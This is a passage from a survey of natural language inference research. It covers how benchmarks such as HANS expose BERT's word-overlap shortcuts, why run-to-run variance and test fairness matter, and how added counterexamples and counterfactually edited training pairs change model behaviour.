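Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, addressed the main weakness of inoculation, that the extra training examples and the final test come from the same source. They made the two differ in one controlled respect at a time. They turned suitable premises from MNLI into templates and had crowdworkers fill in the blanks, which gave them hundreds of premises per template. They used a BERT model already fine-tuned on MNLI.

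One of Rozen and colleagues' two datasets is about numbers. "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years" entails that it lasted more than 2 years, contradicts that it lasted less than 5, and is neutral about whether it lasted 8. Before any extra training, BERT scored 39.8% overall and 1.7% on the neutral pairs. After training on 10,000 extra examples, it seemed to have learned the task, although its accuracy on MNLI fell by up to 6.5 points as the number of examples grew. Rozen and colleagues noted that, by the logic of inoculation, this success would suggest that BERT had failed because of a gap in MNLI rather than a weakness in the model.

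They then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new sentences with numbers in that range. On numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped improving. The researchers suggested that BERT had mostly memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare.

Their other dataset tests pairs such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", which mean the same. The contradictions are made by deleting the wrong noun. For example, if allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land, it does not follow that they have promised to lend Italy. Before training on extra examples, BERT scored 99.9% on the entailed pairs and 2.3% on the contradictions, the same one-sided pattern as on HANS. After 4,000 extra examples, it scored about 90% on the contradictions, but its MNLI accuracy fell by about 2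 points. It did about as well with verbs that were absent from the extra examples, so it had not simply memorised verbs. But training on simple sentences helped less with long and complex ones than training on complex sentences did.

The experiment by Rozen and colleagues supports the claim that BERT did not work out a general rule from training on numbers between 30 and 49. This is narrower than their conclusion that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers. The training examples contain no information about whether 65 is more than 62, so BERT could only have known this from its pretraining. With a wider range of training numbers, BERT might have learned a better rule, or it might only have memorised more pairs.

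### Whether the training data could have taught the inference

In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argued that a failure is evidence against a model only if its training data was sufficient to teach what the test requires. They call a test *fair* if it meets this condition.

Their definition of fair training data applies to tasks where the answer for a whole sentence is built up from answers for its parts. The data is fair if a simple learner could use it to get the whole task right. This learner is told how each sentence divides into parts and what the correct value of each part is, and it memorises what every operation produces for every input it has seen.

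For example, to work out whether a sentence such as "if true then not false" is true, a model must know what "not" does to true and to false, and what "if … then" gives for each of the four combinations of true and false. Geiger and colleagues wrote eight such sentences and showed that four of them cover all of these cases, so it is fair to train a model on those four and test it on the others. If the training sentences never applied "not" to a false statement, the data would not determine what "not" does there, and we could learn nothing about the model from a wrong answer.

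The team then built a fair NLI dataset from artificial sentences with words such as "every", "some", "no" and "not", using a theorem prover to assign the labels. Standard neural networks of the time failed on it. Only networks designed for the task, which combine the premise and hypothesis piece by piece, scored highly, and they still made mistakes. The training data does not explain these failures. However, the language is artificial and the networks date from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about later models or ordinary text.

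Researchers still disagree about what Geiger and colleagues' definition of a fair test implies. COGS tests whether models can interpret familiar words in new sentence structures. One of its tasks attaches phrases such as "near the lawyer" to the subject of a sentence, where they never appear in training. This task is unfair under the definition, but *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) argues that the definition's condition may be sufficient for a fair test without being necessary, and that a task may be hard without being impossible. The argument seems logically right, since a learner with suitable built-in assumptions can succeed with less data than one that only memorises.

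HANS has not been proven fair, although McCoy and colleagues did check that each of its verbs was common enough in MNLI. Decomposable Attention is clearly limited by its design, because it ignores word order and so cannot tell "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors". McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data for the other models' failures. Earlier research had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues doubted that fine-tuning on MNLI had erased this ability, and thought it more likely that BERT could not learn from MNLI how to use it for inference. Yet MNLI must contain some useful evidence, because SPINN did better than ESIM on two of the three groups of non-entailed pairs after training on the same data. SPINN's access to grammatical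 structure presumably helped it use that evidence.

The test's fairness matters more for assigning blame than for deciding whether to rely on the model, since a model that confuses who visited whom is unreliable on such sentences whatever the cause.

### Variation between training runs

A model's score also depends on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same training data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

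On MNLI's development set the 100 models were nearly identical, scoring between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On the non-entailed pairs in HANS they were much less alike:

| Non-entailed pairs in HANS | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| – subject/object swaps | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
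| – passives | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

The original HANS result from 2019, in which BERT got none of the subject/object swaps right, came from a single run. Other runs of the same procedure got two-thirds of them right. The findings of failure on passives and on the subsequence group are much more reliable, since even the best of 100 runs did badly on them.

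The variation also bears on whether the model or the data is at fault. Models that fit MNLI equally well answer the subject-object swaps very differently, so MNLI's training data evidently does not determine whether BERT learns to distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest two remedies: models with stronger built-in assumptions about language, and training sets that represent more kinds of sentence. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that the better and worse of these 100 models lie in separate "basins", regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. A model that has settled into one basin is unlikely to move to the other. Even the best score on the lexical overlap group was only 55%, when random guessing would get 50%.

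The practical consequence is that a comparison based on one run of each method can be worthless. Suppose someone changes the training data and the lexical overlap score rises by 15 points. If both methods vary as much as BERT did, the standard error of the difference between their averages over *n* runs each is

12 × √(2/*n*) points.

This is 17 points for one run each, so a rise of 15 could easily be luck. It falls to about 8 points with five runs each and about 5 with ten.

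Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explained why some suites are so unstable. They trained several encoder models ten times each and tested them on HANS, the stress tests and other sets. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if a model gets example *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The variance of accuracy on *N* examples is then the sum of two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σᵢ Var(*C*ᵢ) + (2/*N*²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ).

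The first sum measures how much the answer to each example changes from run to run, and the second measures how much the answers to different examples change together. If those changes are unrelated across examples, the second sum is close to zero and a large test set gives a steady score. The table shows the square root of each quantity for BERT, in percentage points.

| | MNLI, matched | HANS | Numerical reasoning |
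|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.24 | 1.51 | 3.76 |
| Examples changing individually | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Examples changing together | 0.16 | 1.51 | 3.74 |

Nearly all of the instability in HANS scores comes from predictions on different examples changing together. Pairs from the same template are so alike that a model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. By these figures, the 30,000 pairs in HANS give a score about as steady as 130 unrelated pairs would, and generating more pairs from the same templates would not make it steadier.

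The total for HANS is much smaller than the 12 points in the previous table because it covers the whole suite, including the entailed pairs, which BERT almost always gets right. An overall score for HANS therefore does not show most of the variation.

Choosing the best version of a model by its MNLI score does not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that during training, scores on SNLI and the two halves of MNLI had correlations above 0.95 with one another but low correlations with scores on most suites. They also tried choosing versions with 80% of a suite and testing on the remaining 20%. For HANS, this raised the average from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation barely fell, from 1.57 to 1.51 points. They advised researchers to report several runs and both parts of the variance, and to build more varied suites.

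Scores on more varied suites seem to vary less from run to run. *ConjNLI* (2020), which tests inferences from sentences with conjunctions such as "and" and "or", reports a standard deviation of 0.59 points over ten runs of RoBERTa. But many researchers publish scores without any measure of chance variation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the review's figure as 16%, for papers published between 2018 and 2024.

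### Whether the suites are too hard or too artificial

A suite might also be unfair because people would fail it too. To check this, McCoy and colleagues gave HANS pairs to crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and to three linguists who had not heard of the project. They divided HANS into 114 kinds of example, took 20 examples of each kind, and had five workers judge each example. Each worker also judged ten very easy pairs, such as a sentence paired with itself. The team excluded anyone who got one of these wrong, which left 95 of 200 people.

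On HANS, the crowdworkers averaged 76%, even after the team had removed the careless ones, and the linguists averaged 97%. An earlier study measured 92% for crowdworkers on MNLI, so HANS is harder for ordinary readers. Some of its sentences are known to mislead people. In a 2001 psychology experiment, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin.

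The objection is therefore partly right, and 100% is the wrong standard for comparing a model with an ordinary reader. But difficulty cannot explain the pattern of the models' errors. The crowdworkers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs. BERT was right on at least 95% of the entailed pairs in each group and at most 16% of the non-entailed pairs. People who found the sentences confusing made mistakes on both kinds of pair, whereas the models nearly always answered "entailment". These averages over the whole suite show that people do not rely on word overlap throughout HANS, though they may still rely on it for particular constructions, such as the sentence about Jerry.

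The linguists' 97% accuracy is evidence that the labels are mostly right and that a careful reader can work them out. But there were only three linguists, and ten of the 124 examples each one judged were easy controls. Someone using the looser standard of ordinary NLI can think a correct label is wrong, which may account for some of the crowdworkers' errors.

A better objection is that the test sentences are artificial. Few people write "The lawyer by the actor ran" or end a sentence with "and false is not true". An unusual sentence may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the shortcut the suite is meant to test. HANS partly controls for this by including entailed pairs in the same style. If odd wording alone were the problem, models would presumably get many of those pairs wrong too.

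More seriously, a suite's score does not estimate how often a model will make mistakes in use. Pairs that contradict the overlap rule and contain no negation make up 0.03% of MNLI's training set but half of HANS. A model that labels only 5% of those pairs correctly in HANS may rarely be given one in ordinary text. How much its failure matters depends on the text it will process. It would matter a good deal with legal documents, where confusing who paid whom is a serious error.

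Recent research treats such problems as questions of *construct validity*, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* found that benchmark builders often took tasks from existing sources without making sure that they represented the target ability, and that nearly every paper it reviewed had a weakness in at least one area. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) examined HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and found widespread flaws of many kinds. It argues that faults such as bad grammar and typos keep a benchmark from adequately measuring its target ability. Both papers are about benchmarks in general, but their criticism also applies to NLI suites. The three rules for the numerical reasoning test are a clear example of low construct validity.

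### Why passing proves less than failing

If a model tested on a well-controlled suite is right on nearly all the pairs where a shortcut works and wrong on nearly all the pairs where the shortcut fails, it behaves as if it used that shortcut or a very similar one. It may be unclear which, because two shortcuts can give the same answers. For example, the overlap rule and the subsequence rule agree on every subsequence pair in HANS, so a low score on those pairs is consistent with either rule.

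Passing a suite shows much less than failing one, because a model can avoid one shortcut and use another. Of the 100 BERT runs, the best on subject/object swaps got 66% right, but no run got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". Both kinds of pair test whether a model identifies who did what to whom, so a suite with only the swaps would have made the best run look far more capable than it was.

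A model may also pass because it has learned the suite's particular patterns. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, put a single giveaway word, such as "nobody" or "cats", in front of SNLI hypotheses. The accuracy of a small ELECTRA model on entailed pairs fell from 90.2% to 25.8%. They then trained it further on 6,000 examples, half of them with such words added, and its accuracy on the altered pairs rose to 90.1%. It lost only 1.3 points on ordinary entailed pairs. In inoculation terms, the gap closed. But the same procedure produced the altered pairs for both training and the final test, so the result cannot show whether the model would resist a giveaway word that was not in its training examples.

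Repeating the test does not make a pass more convincing. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of the ability it is meant to measure. Varying the test inputs gives more useful evidence, for example by replacing "false is not true" with other phrases, using numbers outside the training range, or testing passives as well as swaps. Each such test that a model passes eliminates some of the simple rules that could explain its earlier scores, though no finite set of tests can eliminate all of them.

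## Adding counterexamples to the training data

The most direct way to stop a model from using the overlap rule is to add training pairs for which the rule gives the wrong label. When a model trains on a pair, the correction to its score for the right label is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that label. Suppose a model uses only word overlap, and gives entailment a probability of 0.892 whenever every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. MNLI's 2,158 supporting pairs then raise the entailment score in proportion to 2,158 × 0.108 ≈ 233, and its 261 counterexamples lower it in proportion to 261 × 0.892 ≈ 233. These corrections cancel, so training leaves the rule in place.

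A model can respond to extra counterexamples in two ways. It can lower the probability of entailment for every pair with complete overlap, or it can learn a feature that separates the entailed pairs from the others, such as who did what to whom. Only the second is an improvement, because the first raises accuracy on non-entailed pairs but lowers it on entailed ones. A gain on the non-entailed half of HANS is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself. Average accuracy across the two halves is a better measure, because a model that can't distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs averages about 50% however often it predicts entailment.

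The table shows how often the overlap rule would correctly label the training pairs it applies to after each of the two best-known additions to MNLI. The smaller addition comes in three sizes.

| Training data | Pairs that support the rule | Counterexamples | Rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| MNLI + 101 subject/object swaps | 2,158 | 362 | 86% |
| MNLI + 405 swaps | 2,158 | 666 | 76% |
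| MNLI + 1,215 swaps | 2,158 | 1,476 | 59% |
| MNLI + 30,000 pairs like those in HANS | 17,158 | 15,261 | 53% |

The rule is right more often than not in every row, so a model that used only overlap would still answer "entailment" every time, even after the largest addition. If an addition changes a model's answers, the model must also be using other information, though not necessarily the grammar of the sentence.

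### Training on HANS's own templates

McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs, equal to about 8% of MNLI's training set. The new pairs came from the same thirty templates as HANS but included none of its examples. BERT then scored 100% on each of the six parts of HANS, ESIM scored 99–100%, and SPINN scored at least 90%. Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right but 100% of the non-entailed constituent pairs, presumably because single words such as "if" and "probably" indicate the correct label in those pairs.

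With counterexamples added to the training data, accuracy on MNLI rose slightly for BERT (84.1% to 84.4%) and ESIM (77.3% to 77.6%) but fell for Decomposable Attention (72.4% to 66.0%) and SPINN (67.0% to 63.9%).

A perfect score on templates that were in the training data could mean that BERT had memorised them. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments per model, each training without a different six of the thirty templates and testing on those six, so that every template was left out once. BERT averaged 56% on the fifteen non-entailed templates when they were left out of training, compared with 12% after training on MNLI alone. But its average on the fifteen entailed templates fell from 98% to 73%. Much of the gain on unfamiliar constructions therefore came with a greater tendency to predict non-entailment whatever the template.

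The averages hide large differences between constructions. For each row of the next table, the same experiment left both the entailed and the non-entailed version of the construction out of the added training examples. The first figure is BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI alone, and the second is after training with the added examples.

| Construction missing from the added data | Not entailed | Entailed |
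|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases (lexical overlap group) | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clauses (lexical overlap group) | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Opening adverbs ("probably", "certainly") | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clause after "said", "remembered" and similar verbs | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Clause after "unless", "because" and similar words | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
| Main clause beside "unless", "although" and similar words | 0% → 17% | 100% → 97% |

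The first three rows are good evidence of transfer. BERT learned from other constructions that overlap is unreliable, and it could then distinguish "Probably the artists saw the authors" from "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" without any such pair in the added data. It must already have encoded the difference between the adverbs. The last column shows that the fifth row is not a success. BERT correctly rejected "The senators ran" after "Unless the senators ran", but it also wrongly rejected nearly every clause after "because", which suggests that it was rejecting the whole construction.

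The worst result was on passives. When the added data had no entailed passives, BERT's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 0%. McCoy and colleagues thought BERT had probably learned from the many non-entailed passives still in the data that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis. A second experiment fits this explanation. When the added data had entailed passives but no non-entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on the non-entailed ones. The other three models also scored 0% in both experiments. A set of counterexamples can evidently create a new shortcut if a construction appears in it with only one label.

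McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparatives, a construction absent from HANS, using a dataset that Dasgupta and colleagues built in 2018. In one pair, the premise is that a famous and arrogant cat is no nastier than a dog wearing glasses and a white dress, and the hypothesis swaps the cat and the dog. The vocabulary differs from that of HANS, and many of the sentences are implausible. The 30,000 added examples raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short non-entailed pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Accuracy on entailed pairs stayed at 100%, so the gain here did not come from labeling more pairs as non-entailed regardless of the correct answer. The researchers suspected that the short pairs benefited more because most sentences in HANS are short.

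### Swapping subjects and objects in MNLI sentences

Thirty thousand template sentences are a large and uniform addition. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, asked whether a few hundred counterexamples made from ordinary MNLI sentences would do. They called their most successful procedure *inversion with a transformed hypothesis*:

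1. Using the grammatical analyses supplied with MNLI, find hypotheses whose main clause has a subject, a verb and one object. Skip pronouns, the verbs "be" and "have", and the telephone conversations, whose analyses are less reliable.
2. Discard the original premise and use the hypothesis as the new premise. An example is "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos."
3. Exchange the subject and object to get the new hypothesis. Keep the tense and adjust the verb if necessary, which gives "16 El Grecos contain this small collection."
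4. Label the pair as not entailed.

The program makes some strange sentences, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage". Some labels are also doubtful, because if the buyer met the seller, the seller presumably met the buyer. Min and colleagues accepted these faults and found no loss of accuracy on MNLI.

They compared this procedure with several others. One kept the original MNLI premise and swapped only the hypothesis. Another turned sentences into the passive. A control condition scrambled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label, to see whether BERT could learn from nonsense that nothing follows reliably when word order is lost. Each method produced sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs, and the researchers added one set at a time to MNLI's training data. They fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each size of the best method and five times for the others. Their baseline was the average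 of 100 BERT runs on MNLI alone. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS:

| Added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, old hypothesis as premise | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Swap, original premise | 7% | 40% | 44% |
| Passive, old hypothesis as premise | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| Swaps and passives mixed, old hypothesis as premise | 32% | 64% | 71% |
| Scrambled words, random label | 26% | 19% | 35% |
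| None (MNLI alone) | 28% | 28% | 28% |

The best method raised accuracy from 28% to 73%. If its runs vary as much as the baseline's, the standard error of this difference is about 3 points, so the gain is too large to be due to chance. With only five runs, differences of up to about 10 points could be due to chance, and the scrambled sentences had no clear effect. Adding the best method's pairs left BERT's accuracy on MNLI at 84%.

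Keeping the original premise probably worked less well because it often does not produce a counterexample. The original premise for the El Greco sentence is "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection", which does not include the verb "contain", so the overlap rule does not cover the new pair. The drop in accuracy from 28% to 7% after adding 101 of these pairs is harder to explain. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) found in artificial learning problems that adding counterexamples often hurts before it helps, which may be what happened here.

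However, BERT's accuracy on entailed lexical overlap pairs fell from 96% to 77%. Its average across the entailed and non-entailed halves therefore rose by only 13 points, from 62% to 75%, compared with 45 points on the non-entailed half alone. Its total score on HANS rose only from 57% to 62%. Min and colleagues concluded that BERT had stopped using the overlap rule, because it was now about equally accurate whether the rule was right or wrong. That is reasonable for the lexical overlap pairs.

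Average accuracy barely changed on the other two groups. On subsequence pairs it rose from 52% to 54%, because accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 5% to 23% but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 99% to 85%. On constituent pairs it rose from 56% to about 58%. Min and colleagues highlighted one larger gain within the subsequence group, on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where accuracy rose from 2% to 50%. But BERT also began to reject similar-looking entailed pairs, and its accuracy on pairs such as "The artists avoided the actors that performed" and "The artists avoided the actors" fell from 99% to 71%.

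### Unused knowledge and missing knowledge

Min and colleagues designed the experiment to decide between two explanations of why BERT fails on HANS. According to the *missed connection* hypothesis, BERT learned the relevant grammar in pretraining, but MNLI has too few examples to show that grammar matters for inference. A small number of counterexamples of one kind should then be enough, and the benefit should spread to other constructions. According to the *representational inadequacy* hypothesis, BERT lacks some of the grammar. It would have to learn from scratch how each construction affects inference, so it would need many more examples, and the benefit would hardly spread.

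The small number of examples needed favours the first hypothesis. BERT's accuracy on subject/object swaps in HANS rose from 19% to 53% with 101 added pairs and to 100% with 405, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI's training set. The added sentences came from ordinary text and shared little vocabulary with HANS, so BERT had not memorised HANS sentences. A few hundred pairs also seem too few to teach BERT the difference between subjects and objects from scratch.

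The evidence on whether the benefit spreads is more mixed. Four constructions in the lexical overlap group have both an entailed and a non-entailed version. The table compares MNLI alone with MNLI plus 1,215 swaps:

| Construction | Not entailed | Entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 71% → 88% |
| Relative clauses | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
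| Conjunctions | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 74% |
| Passives | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 51% → 40% |

None of the added pairs was designed to teach relative clauses, but BERT became much better at recognizing that a sentence like "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists". Min and colleagues took this as evidence that the swaps had led BERT to use its general knowledge of sentence structure. They thought passives might be an exception, because pretraining may not have taught BERT enough about them for a small set of added examples to draw on.

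A simpler rule, answering "entailment" only when the hypothesis keeps the premise's word order, would also explain much of the same pattern. It gives the right answers on the first three constructions, where entailed hypotheses keep the order and the others change it. Passives reverse this relationship. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", which keeps the order, but does entail "The managers helped the senators", which reverses it. Before the swaps were added, BERT accepted nearly all the passive hypotheses of both kinds. Afterwards it accepted 87% of those that kept the order and 67% of those that reversed it, so its average accuracy on passives fell to 40%, worse than random guessing. BERT also hardly improved on the subsequence and constituent groups, where every hypothesis keeps the order.

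BERT cannot have followed this word-order rule strictly, or it would have rejected all the reversed passives. But the swaps do seem to have partly taught it to reject pairs whose word order changes, which requires less grammar than working out who did what. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* makes this more plausible. In its artificial problems, models tended to move to a new shortcut instead of the intended rule when counterexamples were about 1% of the training data or less, and Min and colleagues' largest set was 0.3% of MNLI. The artificial problems isolate the effect well but are much simpler than NLI, so they show only that such a change can happen.

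The failure on passives is also weak evidence that BERT lacks knowledge of them. Adding 1,215 passive pairs left its accuracy on non-entailed passives at 1%, but those pairs usually had the passive in the hypothesis, while HANS has it in the premise. Min and colleagues suggested that BERT might have learned to pay attention to word order only when markers such as "by" were present. With McCoy and colleagues' 30,000 additions, BERT got all the passives right, which shows it could learn to label them given enough examples. But those examples used the same templates as the test, so this result doesn't show whether BERT understood passives either. The experiments support the view that BERT failed on subject/object swaps largely because it didn't use knowledge it already had, but they don't settle whether the same is true of passives.

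### Counterexamples that MNLI already contains

If a few hundred counterexamples can change BERT this much, the ones already in MNLI may matter too. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) argued in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that these existing counterexamples account for pretrained models' better HANS scores. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, and the two teams probably used different rules for matching words.

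Tu and colleagues trained each model five times. A version of BERT without pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, no better than chance, while the usual pretrained version scored 62.5%. The larger BERT scored 71.4%, and the smaller and larger versions of RoBERTa scored 74.1% and 77.1%. A common explanation is that pretraining on large amounts of varied text prepares a model for unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

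To test this, the researchers sorted MNLI's non-entailed pairs by how much of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, then removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. HANS scores fell for every model. When the share removed reached 6.4%, most of the pretrained models performed close to random guessing, as badly as the models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. The larger RoBERTa's size and pretraining made it only slightly more resistant.

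This is strong evidence that pretrained models need counterexamples in the fine-tuning data to avoid the overlap rule. Pretraining seems to help them learn more from each one. The removed pairs eventually numbered in the tens of thousands, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, so pairs with high but incomplete overlap probably help too. If so, counting only perfect counterexamples underestimates how much useful evidence a dataset contains.

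Models also learn slowly from these rare pairs. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 passes over the data instead of the usual three or four. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Loss on the high-overlap, non-entailed training pairs took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Training usually stops when accuracy on ordinary examples stops improving, so the model may not have finished learning from the counterexamples.

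*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes significantly improved its HANS scores. However, the gain from longer training is smaller than Tu and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compared their 62.5% with 53.8% from one earlier run, but the 100 runs with three passes averaged 57%.

Tu and colleagues also trained BERT on MNLI together with related datasets, including SNLI and two sets of paraphrases. Its HANS score rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, while its MNLI score fell by 0.8 points. RoBERTa did not benefit. Nearly all of BERT's gain was on lexical overlap, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. On subsequence pairs, it rose only from 52.7% to 53.1%. The researchers noted that 85% of the 727 counterexamples belong to the lexical overlap group, so BERT had few examples of the other two groups to learn from.

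The same unevenness appears in *UNMASK* (2026), which tested five methods meant to make BERT rely less on shortcuts. After ordinary training, BERT scored 9.5% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, 1.4% on subsequence pairs and 5.3% on constituent pairs. All five methods helped most with lexical overlap. LEACE had the most even gains, raising the three scores to 50%, 36% and 34%, but it lowered BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs to 72%. A method that draws on counterexamples in the training data will presumably do little for a construction when the data contain hardly any counterexamples of that type.

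### How varied the added examples must be

The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on what it has to learn from them. Tu and colleagues compared HANS with PAWS, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. PAWS contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" They fine-tuned models directly on up to 11,990 examples from each dataset. The models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with all the examples. PAWS sentences have more complex grammar and average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS. A few hundred added examples may be enough for HANS partly because it is so regular.

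Rozen and colleagues measured the effect of sentence complexity separately. For pairs like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", they classed a premise as simple if it had fewer than 16 words and its verb was near the top of the grammatical structure. Complex premises had more than 25 words and a deeply embedded verb. BERT did well on simple sentences whether it had trained on simple or complex ones, but training on simple sentences helped less with complex ones. New verbs had caused no trouble, so the added set needed many sentence structures but few different verbs. This also fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that adding short examples helped little with long comparatives.

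For number comparisons, by contrast, the added examples needed variety in number range more than in sentence complexity. After training on 3,000 examples, a change in sentence complexity lowered BERT's score by at most 3.2 points, presumably because it could find a phrase such as "more than 7" without analysing the rest of the sentence. BERT had more trouble with unfamiliar number ranges, and found numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 about as hard as those from 200 to 299. There is no general answer to how varied an added set should be, because it has to vary in whatever property the model would otherwise memorise. Rozen and colleagues could identify that property only by varying one at a time.

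The order of training may also matter. Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI first and on the extra examples afterwards, and its accuracy on MNLI fell. McCoy and colleagues mixed their examples into MNLI, as did Min and colleagues, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI did not fall. The added examples also differed between these studies, so the comparison isn't clean, but a model would plausibly forget less if MNLI pairs kept appearing in training. Rozen and colleagues suggested training on both kinds of data together.

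All these additions also require someone to identify the shortcut first. Moosavi and colleagues worried that a model would overfit to the chosen counterexamples, and tried a change that targets no particular shortcut. They extended each training sentence with a list of its verbs, including who did each action and to what. For "Someone takes the drink, then holds it", the list records that someone takes the drink and that someone holds it. They did not change the test sentences.

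With this change, BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap group of HANS, with entailed and non-entailed examples combined, rose from 62.9% to 69.8%. It gained between 0.2 and 2.3 points on the other two groups, the Hard part of MNLI and three stress tests. Given the variation over five runs, even the largest gain could be chance, but none of the scores fell, which is encouraging. RoBERTa did slightly worse on most of the tests. It was already much better than BERT on HANS, and Moosavi and colleagues concluded that researchers should test such methods on more than one model.

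Their other experiment shows that removing the link between a cue and a label may not stop a model from relying on the cue. In the SWAG dataset, a model reads a premise describing a scene and chooses the most likely of several endings. Word overlap with the premise doesn't help identify the right ending, and a classifier that used only overlap scored 26%, about the same as random guessing. Yet BERT trained on SWAG strongly preferred endings that repeated the premise. It scored 81.1% on ordinary SWAG items. Its score fell to 27.7% when one wrong ending was the premise with its subject and object swapped, as in "a key holds up someone", and to 18.3% when one was the premise with its verb replaced by an antonym.

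SWAG's training data did not reward BERT for preferring overlap, but it probably contained few wrong endings that copied the premise almost word for word, so BERT had little chance to learn to reject them. Similarly, a model trained on an NLI dataset where overlap does not predict the label on average could still use the overlap shortcut, unless the dataset includes pairs whose hypothesis overlaps completely with the premise but is not entailed by it.

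## Training on minimally edited pairs

*Counterfactual edits* are small changes to an example that change its correct label. Gardner and colleagues made such edits to test models, but edited pairs can also serve as training data. If two premise-hypothesis pairs differ in only a few words but have different labels, those words must account for the difference. Cues that both pairs share then stop predicting the label, so training on such pairs might counter a shortcut that nobody has identified.

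Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried this with pairs from SNLI. One premise was "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise". Crowdworkers rewrote its hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels:

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The man has no glasses. (original) | Contradiction |
| The man wears glasses. | Entailment |
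| The man wears bifocals. | Neutral |

Workers also edited premises. "A woman is cutting something with scissors" entails "A woman uses a tool", but after a worker changed the premise to "A woman is reading something about scissors", the team counted the pair as a contradiction.

The idea comes from research on causation. Kaushik and colleagues call a feature spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. Making the man in the first premise young would not change any of the three labels, so a careful worker does not edit the word "older". The word then appears equally often with each label.

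Premise edits and hypothesis edits weaken different cues. When only the premise changes, the same hypothesis appears with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can learn nothing from it. Hypothesis edits do not guarantee this. In the table, for example, a worker turned the contradiction into an entailment by removing "no", which strengthens the link between "no" and contradiction.

### Five versions of each pair

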